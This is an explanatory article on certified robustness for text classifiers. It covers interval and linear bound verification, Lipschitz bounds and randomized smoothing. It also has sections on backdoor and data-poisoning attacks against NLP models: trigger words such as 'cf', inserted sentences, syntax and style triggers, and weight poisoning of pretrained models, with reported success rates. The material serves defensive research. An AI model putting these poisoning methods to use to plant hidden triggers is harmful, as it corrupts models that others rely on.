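# Certified robustness for text classifiers and language models: from adversarial edits to backdoor attacks

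## What a certificate promises and what a backdoor does

Certified robustness is the area of machine-learning security that tries to prove mathematically that an attacker who stays within stated limits cannot change the category a model assigns to a given input. Researchers first developed the methods for images, and have had methods for text since 2019. Text classifiers filter spam, flag abusive comments and sort customer reviews, and many people would benefit from their errors.

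Most of that work concerns an attacker who alters a text after the model has finished training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead corrupts the training data so that a chosen word or phrase later changes the model's answer. A proof that a model is robust to edited texts does not necessarily hold when its training data has been corrupted.

The running example is a sentiment classifier that labels film reviews as "positive" or "negative". An attacker wants it to label a negative review as positive.

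### Editing the review

The attacker's simplest option is to reword the review. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) studies an attacker who may replace any word with a near-synonym from a fixed list. Each word has at most eight substitutes, but the median review in the dataset still had 10^31 permitted variants. Some of the successful swaps look trivial. In one review, whose writer had finally "found" a worse movie, changing "found" to "discovered" turned the classifier's answer from negative to positive. An automated search for damaging swaps reduced the accuracy of three ordinarily trained classifiers to below 10%, including one that had scored 89% on unaltered reviews.

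This is a test-time attack, which edits the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. Proving anything about it requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. Here the attacker may replace any number of words in the review, but only with listed neighbours, and may not insert or delete words. Threat models usually assume the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, so that the proof does not depend on secrecy.

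A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within the threat model changes the model's answer. If B(x) is the set of all texts the attacker can turn the review x into, the certificate proves that the classifier gives every text in B(x) the same label as x. This covers all 10^31 variants, including those no one has tried, but no text outside B(x). For example, the proof of Jia and colleagues does not apply if the attacker adds one word to the review.

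Many threat models have an adjustable attack size. For text, a natural measure is edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The certified radius of an input is the largest attack size that its certificate covers. A review with a certified radius of 2 keeps its label under up to two word edits, but three might change it. Radii vary because a classifier is closer to changing its answer on some texts than on others.

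### Proof against measurement

The other way to judge a classifier is to attack it and count how often the attack succeeds, but the result depends on the attack. A damaging edit may exist even if a search fails to find one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good on such tests. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, describe attacks and proofs as bounding robustness from above and below. An attack overestimates a model's robustness when it misses a damaging edit, while a proof usually underestimates it because it may fail to certify an input that is safe.

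Jia and colleagues reported accuracy under the automated attack and certified accuracy for the same thousand reviews. Their best classifier, trained for certification, answered 75.0% correctly under attack, and they could certify 74.2%. Its true accuracy against the worst permitted swaps therefore lies between those two figures. Another classifier, trained on extra copies of the reviews with random swaps, scored 33.0% under attack and 0.0% certified, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 33.0%.

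The second proof is correct but useless. A certificate is sound if it never covers an input whose label a permitted attack can change, and both of these methods are sound. A method is tight if it also certifies nearly every input whose label no permitted attack can change. Better programming will not remove one cause of looseness. Li and colleagues point out that deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for common kinds of neural network, and methods that scale give up exactness. Cohen and colleagues use "tight" in a narrower sense, common in theorems, to mean that no larger radius follows from the information the proof uses. The classifier may still be more robust than their bound shows.

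Proofs also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate always holds, while a probabilistic one relies on sampling and has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues, for example, ran 100,000 randomly altered copies of an image through a classifier and calculated a certified radius from the share of copies that received each label. They limited the chance of returning too large a radius to at most 0.1%, which people usually report as 99.9% confidence. This risk comes from the defender's random sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill. Across a thousand inputs at this setting, the expected number of faulty certificates is at most one.

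A system that relies on sampling can also abstain, meaning that it returns no label when the leading label's margin among the samples is too small. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the abstention rate was 12% with 100 samples per image and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change the label, but may still be able to force an abstention by pushing the vote close enough to a tie. For a spam filter, the effect of such an attack depends largely on how unlabelled messages are handled.

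### Certified accuracy on ten reviews

A certificate applies to one input. Researchers describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that are certified at a given attack size. Here are ten imaginary reviews, with the certified radius of each measured in word edits.

| Review | True label | Classifier's answer | Certified radius |
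|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | 4 |
| 2 | positive | positive | 0 |
| 3 | negative | negative | 2 |
| 4 | negative | positive | 3 |
| 5 | positive | positive | 1 |
| 6 | negative | negative | 1 |
| 7 | negative | abstains | none |
| 8 | positive | positive | 2 |
| 9 | negative | negative | 3 |
| 10 | positive | negative | 0 |

With no attacker, the classifier labels seven of the ten reviews correctly (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9), so its ordinary accuracy is 70%. Against one edit, certified accuracy is 60%, because review 2 has a radius of 0 and no longer counts. Against two edits, reviews 5 and 6 no longer count either, which leaves 40%. At three edits, only reviews 1 and 9 remain, so certified accuracy is 20%. It falls to 10% at four edits and zero at five or more.

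Review 4 has a valid certificate that no three edits will change its answer. But the answer is wrong, so the certificate shows only that the mistake is stable, and the review never counts towards certified accuracy. The 40% certified accuracy at two edits is a lower bound, and the classifier's real accuracy against the best two-edit attack could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A published certified accuracy is meaningless without an attack size, and two such figures are comparable only if their threat models match.

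### Editing the training data

Now suppose the attacker can edit the classifier's training reviews. The attacker adds the nonsense word "cf" to some of them and makes sure each is labeled "positive". Training strengthens whatever features predict the label, and "cf" predicts it perfectly. The finished classifier handles ordinary reviews about as well as it would have without the tampering. But when the attacker posts a scathing review containing "cf", the classifier marks it positive.

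Poisoning means corrupting some of a model's training data. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger, here "cf". *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from related attacks. Other poisoning attacks mostly aim to make a model worse overall, which its owner can notice. A backdoor barely changes performance on clean texts, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal it. An attacker who swaps synonyms also has to find new edits for every review, while a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance and can reuse it on any text.

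A backdoor attack needs little poisoned data. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained a classifier on 10,000 film reviews and used the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", inserted at random positions, as the trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, or about a hundred reviews, the attack worked around 95% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews changed by less than two percentage points. They assumed the attacker knew neither the model's design nor the training algorithm.

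That 95% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs in an experiment that receive the attacker's label. Researchers normally report it with accuracy on clean texts, as *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) does in its comparison of ten attacks. A low attack success rate for a defended model is encouraging, but it covers only the triggers that researchers tested.

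An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the victim's data. The word "cf" comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), in which the attacker alters a model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, before the victim downloads the model and trains it further on clean reviews. Adding "cf" to one review that called a film "lifeless" raised its score for positive sentiment from 0.10% to 100%. A certificate that covers only changes to the training set does not apply to this attack.

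*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attack on training data. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only examples that already belong to the target class, for instance by adding the trigger "cf" to a positive review and leaving its correct label unchanged. In a mixed-label attack, the attacker may also insert the trigger into negative reviews and relabel them as positive. Clean-label poison is harder to spot because a person checking the labels will find no mistakes.

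Triggers fall into four families. The first inserts a word such as "cf", and the second inserts a whole sentence, such as Dai and Chen's. *Hidden Killer* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third, in which the attacker rephrases the text to follow a rare grammatical pattern. Pei and colleagues give the example "When it comes to this film, it is full of charm", where the opening clause acts as the trigger and no word looks out of place. The fourth, from *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi and colleagues, 2021), uses style. An attacker might rewrite reviews in the style of scripture so that the classifier learns to treat a biblical tone as a sign of praise. Some attackers also alter single characters, which amounts to substituting a word under a certificate that counts words.

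These families are still in use. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) lists insertions and changes of syntax or style as the ways to build a text backdoor. The experiments in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) use an inserted word, an inserted phrase and a sentence structure, with triggers in 10% of the examples outside the target class. The families differ greatly for certification because "cf" is one edit and Dai and Chen's sentence is seven, while a change of structure or style can alter most of the text.

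### The guarantee that a backdoor calls for

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input, so a certificate against it has to cover both. Let F(D, x) be the label that a model trained on dataset D assigns to text x. Here D is the clean training set and D' is the poisoned one, while x is the clean text and x' is the same text with the trigger.

A test-time certificate then states that F(D, x') = F(D, x): with training untouched, the edited review gets the same label. A certificate against poisoning alone states that F(D', x) = F(D, x). What a backdoor calls for is the joint guarantee,

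F(D', x') = F(D, x),

for every D' and every x' within the stated limits. On the left is a classifier that learned from reviews seeded with "cf" and now receives a review containing "cf". On the right is the classifier that would have existed without the attack, with the review as its author wrote it. If the two labels always agree, the attacker has gained nothing. As with review 4 in the table, the shared label may still be wrong, so certified accuracy again counts only the correct ones.

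The equation leaves some conditions unstated. F(D, x) is a definite label only if training on the same data always yields the same model, so Pei and colleagues fix the random seed of their training algorithm. The certificate's meaning also depends on what D contains. For mixed-label attacks, their reference dataset leaves out the trigger but keeps the flipped labels, so the comparison is with a model that has already learned from some mislabelled reviews. In practice, a defender whose data may be poisoned has D' and x' but has never seen D or x. A certificate that requires D and x is a result about a method under test conditions, and it does not by itself tell the defender which of the model's answers to trust.

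According to *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences, researchers had by February 2023 studied certified defences against test-time attacks on text extensively but had not yet extended them to backdoors. Omar called for work on what certified defences could and could not do against backdoors, aimed at "meaningful guarantees in realistic, large-scale settings". Omar singled out training in which many parties hold separate local datasets and combine their updates into one global model.

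Certificates designed for text backdoors have appeared since late 2023, beginning with TextGuard. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extended certification against poisoned training data from models that label text to models that write it. The question now is what these certificates prove and against which attackers.

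## Certifying a trained classifier by bounding its outputs

The first certificates for text classifiers, published in 2019, cover synonym swaps at test time. Such swaps can turn one review into far too many variants to check individually, so these methods compute a range guaranteed to contain the classifier's output for every variant. If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, no combination of swaps can change the label.

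Giving all synonyms the same internal representation ensures that swapping them makes no difference, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group. That group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a sentiment classifier must tell apart.

### One calculation for all variants

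Interval bound propagation certifies a classifier's verdict by bounding its output over all allowed word substitutions. Consider a simple classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. It receives a three-word review in which each word has eight possible substitutes. The scores for the first word and its substitutes lie between 1.2 and 2.0, those for the second between -0.1 and 0.1, and those for the third between -0.9 and -0.4. The lowest possible total is 1.2 - 0.1 - 0.9 = 0.2, and the highest is 2.0 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 1.7. Every possible total is above zero, which certifies the "positive" verdict without checking the 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 variants individually.

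For this classifier the range is exact, because an attacker who picks the lowest-scoring option at each position reaches 0.2. Neural networks are harder to bound. They represent each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. For each number in the list, the method records the smallest and largest values among the permitted words, and these limits together form a box. If a word's two options are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't correspond to any word. A proof for the whole box is valid for the real words inside it, but it also has to cover inputs that no attacker can produce.

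The box then passes through the network one operation at a time. A weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each limit separately, so an interval from -0.3 to 1.2 becomes 0 to 1.2. To bound the product of two uncertain numbers, Jia and colleagues multiply each limit of one by each limit of the other and take the smallest and largest of the four results.

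### Why the range grows too wide

Suppose the total from the example, t, now feeds two neurons. One computes a = ReLU(t) and the other computes b = ReLU(t - 0.5). The network's output is a - b. For any t between 0.2 and 1.7, the output is the smaller of t and 0.5, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and the verdict is always "positive".

Interval arithmetic, however, puts a between 0.2 and 1.7 and b between 0 and 1.2, so its range for a - b is -1.0 to 1.7. The certificate fails because that range includes negative values. The lower bound of -1.0 combines the value of a when t is 0.2 with the value of b when t is 1.7, but no review has both totals at once. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it bounds each neuron separately, even though the two move together.

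Depth makes this worse. A neuron with 100 inputs and weights of plus or minus 0.1 has an interval ten times as wide as those of its inputs, even if the real changes in those inputs mostly cancel out. Three layers of such neurons can widen an interval by a factor of 1,000, even though ReLU never widens one.

### Training on the bound

On IMDB film reviews, Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of reviews for an ordinarily trained convolutional network, a type of network that scans a text through a short sliding window. They dealt with this by training the network on the bound itself. The quantity that training minimises becomes

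(1 - κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where loss measures how wrong an answer is, the worst-case loss is the upper limit from the interval calculation, and κ sets the balance. Training then favours weights that keep the ranges narrow as well as weights that give correct answers.

Training began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. The network also learned to rearrange its word vectors before the boxes were drawn, so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without that step, certified accuracy on the development data never exceeded 52.2%.

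*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem but limits the number of changes, because a box around every position would let all the words change at once even if an attacker could swap only three. The method takes the texts with exactly one change, scales each change by the number allowed, and encloses the resulting points in a simplex, a flat-sided shape with many corners. It calculates the first layer's bounds from those corners and uses ordinary interval bounds for later layers.

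The synonyms came from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and each typo replaced a character with one next to it on an American keyboard. The attacks were small enough that every variant could be checked, although one sentence had 1,436,026 variants with three typos. The interval method needs the equivalent of two runs of the network for any sentence, however many variants it has.

In the table, worst-case accuracy means certified accuracy for Jia and colleagues and exhaustively checked accuracy for Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. Each pair of figures compares ordinary training with training on the bound.

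| Study and data | Permitted attack | Accuracy with no attack | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, IMDB reviews | any number of synonym swaps | 89% → 81% | 0.1% → 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, SNLI sentence pairs | any number of swaps in one sentence | 83% → 79% | 2.3% → 72.7% |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, SST film reviews | up to 3 synonym swaps | 84.8% → 81.7% | 69.8% → 76.5% |
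| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, SST film reviews | up to 3 typos | 79.8% → 74.2% | 10.3% → 73.1% |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, AG News articles | up to 2 typos | 89.5% → 87.6% | 65.1% → 87.1% |

Training on the bound lowered ordinary accuracy by two to eight percentage points. How much robustness it added depended on the attack. PPDB offers few synonyms, so the ordinary SST classifier already withstood most synonym swaps, but it lost most of its accuracy under typos.

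The exhaustive checks also show that testing a classifier with an attack can overstate its robustness. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained another classifier on damaging typos found by an automated attack. It scored 74.9% against that attack but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted typo.

### Transformers

The 2019 experiments used shallow networks. Most language models today are Transformers, which rely on attention. For each word, the network scores the relevance of every word in the text by multiplying vectors, then takes an average weighted by those scores. Both vectors in each product may be uncertain, and from the second layer onwards a change to one word affects every position.

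Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for this architecture in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. The verifier bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the information that intervals lose. In the two-neuron example, a equals t, and b is at most 0.8t - 0.16, the line joining its values at the two ends of the range. So a - b is at least t - (0.8t - 0.16) = 0.2t + 0.16. This lower bound is smallest at t = 0.2, where it equals 0.2, so the linear bounds certify the example that interval bounds could not certify.

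Bounding a product xy takes an extra step. If x ≥ p and y ≥ q, then (x - p)(y - q) ≥ 0. Expanding this gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ qx + py - pq, and a similar argument gives an upper bound.

Shi and colleagues tested Transformers with up to three layers and a hidden size of 256 (the length of each word's vector inside the attention layers). Their attacker could move one word's vector a limited distance in any direction. The table gives the average certified distance for ten Yelp reviews, alongside the average distance to the nearest real word that changed the label.

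| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest damaging word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval bounds are too loose to be useful for Transformers. Linear bounds are much tighter, but on a three-layer model they still certify only about 7% of the distance to the nearest word that would change the prediction. Shi and colleagues did not try to verify BERT, a widely used pretrained Transformer, because they considered tight bounds too hard to obtain for it.

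These radii are also distances between vectors and cannot be converted into a number of word edits. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, acknowledge that the certified region around a word may contain few meaningful words. A positive radius can therefore be correctly certified even if the region contains no usable synonym.

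*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) addressed an attack more relevant to text, in which the attacker can replace every word with any of its synonyms. Its verifier, DeepT, certified Transformers against this attack on long sequences. DeepT uses a shape called a zonotope, which consists of the points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of several fixed directions by any amount between -1 and 1 (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026).

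In the three-word example, the scores become 1.6 + 0.4e₁, 0.1e₂ and -0.65 + 0.25e₃, where each e ranges from -1 to 1. The total is then 0.95 + 0.4e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.25e₃, which again runs from 0.2 to 1.7. Later layers keep using the same e's, so changes shared by two quantities can cancel when one is subtracted from the other. For example, subtracting the total from itself gives zero, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range from -1.5 to 1.5.

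Accounts differ on how much DeepT improved on earlier work. Bonaert and colleagues report average radii 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is faster than Shi and colleagues' approach without certifying more. The two statements may refer to different versions of that approach, since Shi and colleagues tested a slow backward calculation and a faster mixed one.

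Progress since then has been gradual. A product has two equally valid linear lower bounds and two equally valid linear upper bounds, and both 2026 verifiers search for the best blend of each pair for each input. On three-layer Yelp models, this raised the average radius that Huang, Wei and colleagues could certify from 0.130 to 0.142. Checking a single radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the older bounds. The team did not test larger pretrained models, and they left out attacks on more than three positions because the radii would have been too small to compare.

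Liu and colleagues certified models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four. On some inputs to the six-layer models, their certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method. Computing the radius took about 16 minutes per task on SST, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. The guarantee assumed that the attacker could alter only one word.

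### Bounding the effect of each character edit

The interval methods above assume a text of fixed length, so they cannot handle insertions or deletions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. Levenshtein distance is the minimum number of these edits needed to turn one text into another, here counted in characters. Adding "not" and a space to a review takes four edits.

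Their method, LipsLev, starts from the margin, which is the gap between the score of the classifier's chosen label and that of a rival label. Suppose no single character edit can change this gap by more than G, a figure known as a Lipschitz constant. Then k edits cannot change it by more than k × G, and the certified radius is

margin ÷ G, rounded down.

With more than two labels, the certified radius is the smallest result across the competing labels. A review with a margin of 2.6 and a G of 1 has a certified radius of 2, and computing it takes one run of the classifier.

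The difficulty is finding a small enough G. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate one factor for each layer of a convolutional network and multiply the factors. At the first layer, inserting or deleting a character adds or removes its vector, while a substitution replaces one vector with another. This layer's factor is the largest change that any of these edits can cause. Multiplying the factors assumes that one edit causes the largest possible change at every layer, which may never happen.

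Ordinary training on SST-2, a version of the SST film reviews, produced values of G between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured the size of a vector. None of the resulting classifiers was certified on any sentence. Dividing each layer's output by that layer's factor during training keeps G at 1 or below, but it reduced ordinary accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%.

The models in the main experiments had one convolutional layer and a hidden size of 100. The best AG News classifier was 74.8% accurate without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 38.8% at one character edit and 13.9% at two. Testing every possible one-character edit showed that its true accuracy at one edit was 62.1%, so the bound failed to certify more than a third of the articles that were robust to one edit. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per article, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second.

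Certified accuracy varied widely across datasets. At two edits, one classifier reached 75.3% on a collection of fake and genuine news articles, but the best figure on IMDB was 6.8%. The researchers tested only 50 of the news articles. In SST-2 and AG News, longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give two reasons why the method does not extend directly to Transformers. Modern Transformers first group characters into longer units called tokens, and nobody has a bound on how much one character edit can change that grouping. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, which means there is no limit on how sharply its output can change across all possible inputs.

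### When to use this approach

Bounding the outputs makes most sense for a small classifier that the defender can retrain. The certificates are deterministic, so they have no sampling error, unlike certificates that hold with 99.9% confidence, and the simpler ones take little computation once the classifier is trained. Jia and colleagues certified a thousand reviews in five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours. The defender needs white-box access, meaning access to the network's weights and internal structure. Someone who can only send texts to a model and read its answers cannot calculate these bounds, but may be able to use randomized smoothing, which treats the model as a black box.

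When the approach fails, the output range includes more than one label for nearly every text and certified accuracy drops towards zero, but the classifier may still be robust. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found that interval bounds were very loose for ordinarily trained SST classifiers, even though exhaustive checking found a worst-case accuracy of 69.8% for three synonym swaps. Using word vectors that place synonyms closer together increased the number of examples they could certify by up to 33.2%, without training on the bound.

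When a sentence can't be certified against a small enough attack, a defender can run every variant through the classifier to determine exactly whether the classifier is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. No SST test sentence had more than 49 variants with one synonym swap.

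## Certifying a trained classifier by voting over random edits

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary model into a voting classifier and certifies that classifier. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. The proof uses only the vote counts and needs no output bounds or network weights, so the model can be BERT or a commercial language model. The certificate doesn't cover a single run of the model on the unaltered text.

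Cohen and colleagues added numerical noise to image pixels. Text methods usually hide, delete or replace words at random. Researchers have also added randomness to training data to certify against poisoning.

### From votes to a certificate

Suppose a negative film review has 20 words. The defender hides 18 of them at random, shows the other two to a classifier and records the predicted label. After 1,000 repetitions, each with a new random choice of words, "negative" has 920 votes.

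The true vote share is what the defender would get by trying every possible choice of visible words. For this review that would take only 190 runs, but a 231-word review with 23 visible words has more than 10^30 choices, so the defender has to sample.

A sample of 920 votes in 1,000 may overstate the true share by chance. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard calculation from 1934, gives a lower confidence bound on the true share. With an accepted error rate of 5%, the bound is about 0.904, the share at which 920 or more votes would turn up only 5% of the time. In general, for v votes in n copies and an accepted error rate α, the bound is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters v and n - v + 1. For the same observed share, more copies give a higher bound. With 92 votes in 100, the bound is only 0.86.

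The defender picks the leading label from one batch of copies and calculates its bound from a second. Using the same batch for both would inflate the bound of a label that led by luck.

Finally, the defender subtracts the largest change in vote share that the attacker could cause. If the result is above one half, no other label can win and the text is certified. With more than two labels, the defender can instead prove that the leading label stays ahead of the runner-up. The attacker may know the model and the procedure but not the random choices, which the defender makes anew for each text.

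### Hiding words

Suppose the attacker replaces d of the L words in a text, and each copy shows k words. A copy that shows none of the replaced words is the same for the clean text and the attacked one, so the classifier gives it the same label. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(L, k) possible copies, and C(L - d, k) of them show no replaced word. The attacker can therefore change the vote share by at most

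1 - C(L - d, k) / C(L, k).

The bound assumes that every copy showing a replaced word switches sides. It doesn't depend on what the new words are, so it covers synonyms, typos and unrelated words alike. For the 20-word review with two visible words and a vote share of at least 0.90, it gives:

| Words replaced | Largest shift | Vote share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.705 |
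| 3 | 0.284 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.453 |

Replacing four words leaves "negative" with a majority, but replacing five might not, so the certified radius is 4. The bound of 0.86 from only 100 copies would give a radius of 3.

Showing the classifier more of the text weakens the certificate. With five visible words, a vote share of 0.90 certifies only one replacement. With ten, a single replaced word appears in half of the copies, so a unanimous vote cannot certify even one replacement.

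*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, a defence built on this argument. RanMASK replaces hidden words with the placeholder that BERT-style models learn to fill in during pretraining, and it trains the classifier on texts with the same share of words hidden. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, accuracy was 91.1% with 90% of the words hidden, compared with 96.2% with 40% hidden, and the reported median certified radius was five words. On SST-2, the best median was two words, with accuracy down from 92.4% to 83.3%. Hiding 90% of the words reduced SST-2 accuracy to 49.6%, about the same as guessing. Most words in a sports report are related to sport, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, which is missing from nine copies in ten when 90% of the words are hidden.

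The reported radii are larger than the worst-case argument supports. Zeng and colleagues multiply the shift by a factor β, the share of votes for the leading label among copies that show a replaced word. This factor is sound because the leading label can't lose the vote of a copy that already votes for another label. But β depends on which words the attacker picks, and the paper estimates it by the overall vote share, which is an average. An attacker would pick a word such as "dull", and nearly every copy that shows "dull" votes "negative", so β is close to 1. For the 20-word review with a share of 0.91, the paper's estimate certifies five words and the worst-case bound certifies four.

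Their printed algorithm also appears to be off by one. It counts up from zero and returns the first number of words that fails the test, but the certified radius is the last number that passes. This would explain why they report a median radius of one word on SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden. One replaced word would be visible in 80% of the copies, enough to overturn any majority. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence that estimates β in the same way, reports a median radius of one word with only 10% hidden.

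In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) independently tested RanMASK on AG News with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words hidden. They found a similar pattern, with median radii of 2, 4 and 4, compared with the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported.

### Deleting words

The masking proof compares two texts position by position, so it no longer applies when an inserted word shifts every later word. Huang, Marchant and colleagues delete words instead of masking them, which can turn texts of different lengths into the same shorter text. They adapted the method from an earlier malware detector.

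Each word disappears independently with probability p. Suppose the attacker has replaced r words. With probability p^r all of them disappear, and what remains of the attacked text then follows the same distribution as what remains of the clean text when the original words disappear. The vote share can therefore change by at most

1 - p^r.

When a certificate is possible, insertions and deletions do no more damage than replacements, so the same bound covers r edits of any kind.

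With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a vote share of at least 0.95, five edits can lower the share by at most 0.410, leaving at least 0.540. Six edits could lower it by 0.469 to 0.481, which is below one half, so the certified radius is 5. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits. Raising p to 0.95 would increase the radius to 11 for the same vote share, but the classifier would receive half as many words and might not reach that share.

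The radius is much larger if the attacker can only insert words and the defender certifies the text as received. The original is then the received text minus r words. Each copy loses all the inserted words with probability p^r, and the copies that do are distributed exactly like copies of the original. At most 5% of all copies vote against the leading label, so even if all of these are copies that lost the inserted words, they make up at most 0.05 / p^r of that group. This fraction stays below one half for up to 21 inserted words. A certificate calculated on the clean text, to protect it against later insertions, covers only six.

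Huang, Marchant and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on texts with words deleted. The table shows results for the best of three deletion rates on each dataset.

| Dataset and task | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without → with smoothing | Median certified radius in word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 |
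| SpamAssassin, spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 |

At a 90% deletion rate, each copy of an average IMDB review keeps about 23 words. Spam filtering loses little accuracy at this rate, but sentiment classification loses five percentage points. Its certified radius is also only a third of that for spam filtering, although the texts in the two tasks are about equally long.

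Some of that difference is unavoidable. A certificate against any edit also covers edits that ought to change the answer. If "This film is dull" had a radius of 1, the classifier would have to give "This film is brilliant" the same label. An article that is satirical throughout is much harder to turn into real news by changing eight words.

The same team attacked both kinds of classifier, and deletion gave higher accuracy than masking in 38 of 50 comparisons. Deletion did worse against some attacks that insert words, even though the masking certificate doesn't cover insertions. Under Clare, one such attack, accuracy on AG News was 67.9% with deletion and 77.3% with masking. Huang, Marchant and colleagues attribute this to the shorter copies that deletion produces. The classifier processes them about three times faster, so the attack made an average of 8,891 queries within the ten-minute limit,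 compared with 4,253 with masking.

### Swapping every word at once

A radius of five edits is little help against the attacker that Jia and colleagues consider, who may replace every word in a review with a synonym. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which predates the masking and deletion methods, adapts smoothing to this attacker. It gives each word a pool of up to 100 related words and makes each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random member of its pool.

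The certificate depends on how much the pools of synonyms overlap. Suppose the pools of "dull" and "boring" each contain 100 words and share 95. Draws from the two pools can then be paired so that they agree 95% of the time. For each word, the method finds the synonym whose pool overlaps least with the word's own pool and records that overlap as q. If the attacker may change every word, the vote share shifts by at most 1 minus the product of all the q's. With ten words at q = 0.95 and complete overlap for the rest, the product is 0.60 and the shift is at most 0.40. A two-label classifier then needs a vote share of just over 0.90. Ye and colleagues prove that no smaller bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

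Larger pools overlap more, but they also introduce less suitable words. On IMDB, pools of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy. Pools of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, but with pools of 1,000 both figures fell below 68%. The interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7% under the same conditions, so the gain for a small network was modest. Replacing that network with BERT, which interval methods couldn't handle, raised certified accuracy to 87.35%. An undefended BERT model scored 20.1% under an automated synonym attack. On Amazon reviews, the method certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the interval method.

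SAFER assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Zeng and colleagues object that real attacks may draw on up to 50 neighbours per word, generate replacements with a language model or misspell words. Any replacement outside the list voids the certificate. Masking and deletion don't need a list, but their certificates cover only a few edits.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, tried to cover synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion in one framework. They describe each operation as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the word vectors, and they use a different kind of noise for each:

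- For synonym swaps, the noise favours words that are close in meaning, where SAFER draws from its pool evenly.
- For reordering, it shuffles positions uniformly.
- For insertion, it adds Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind used for images, to the word vectors.
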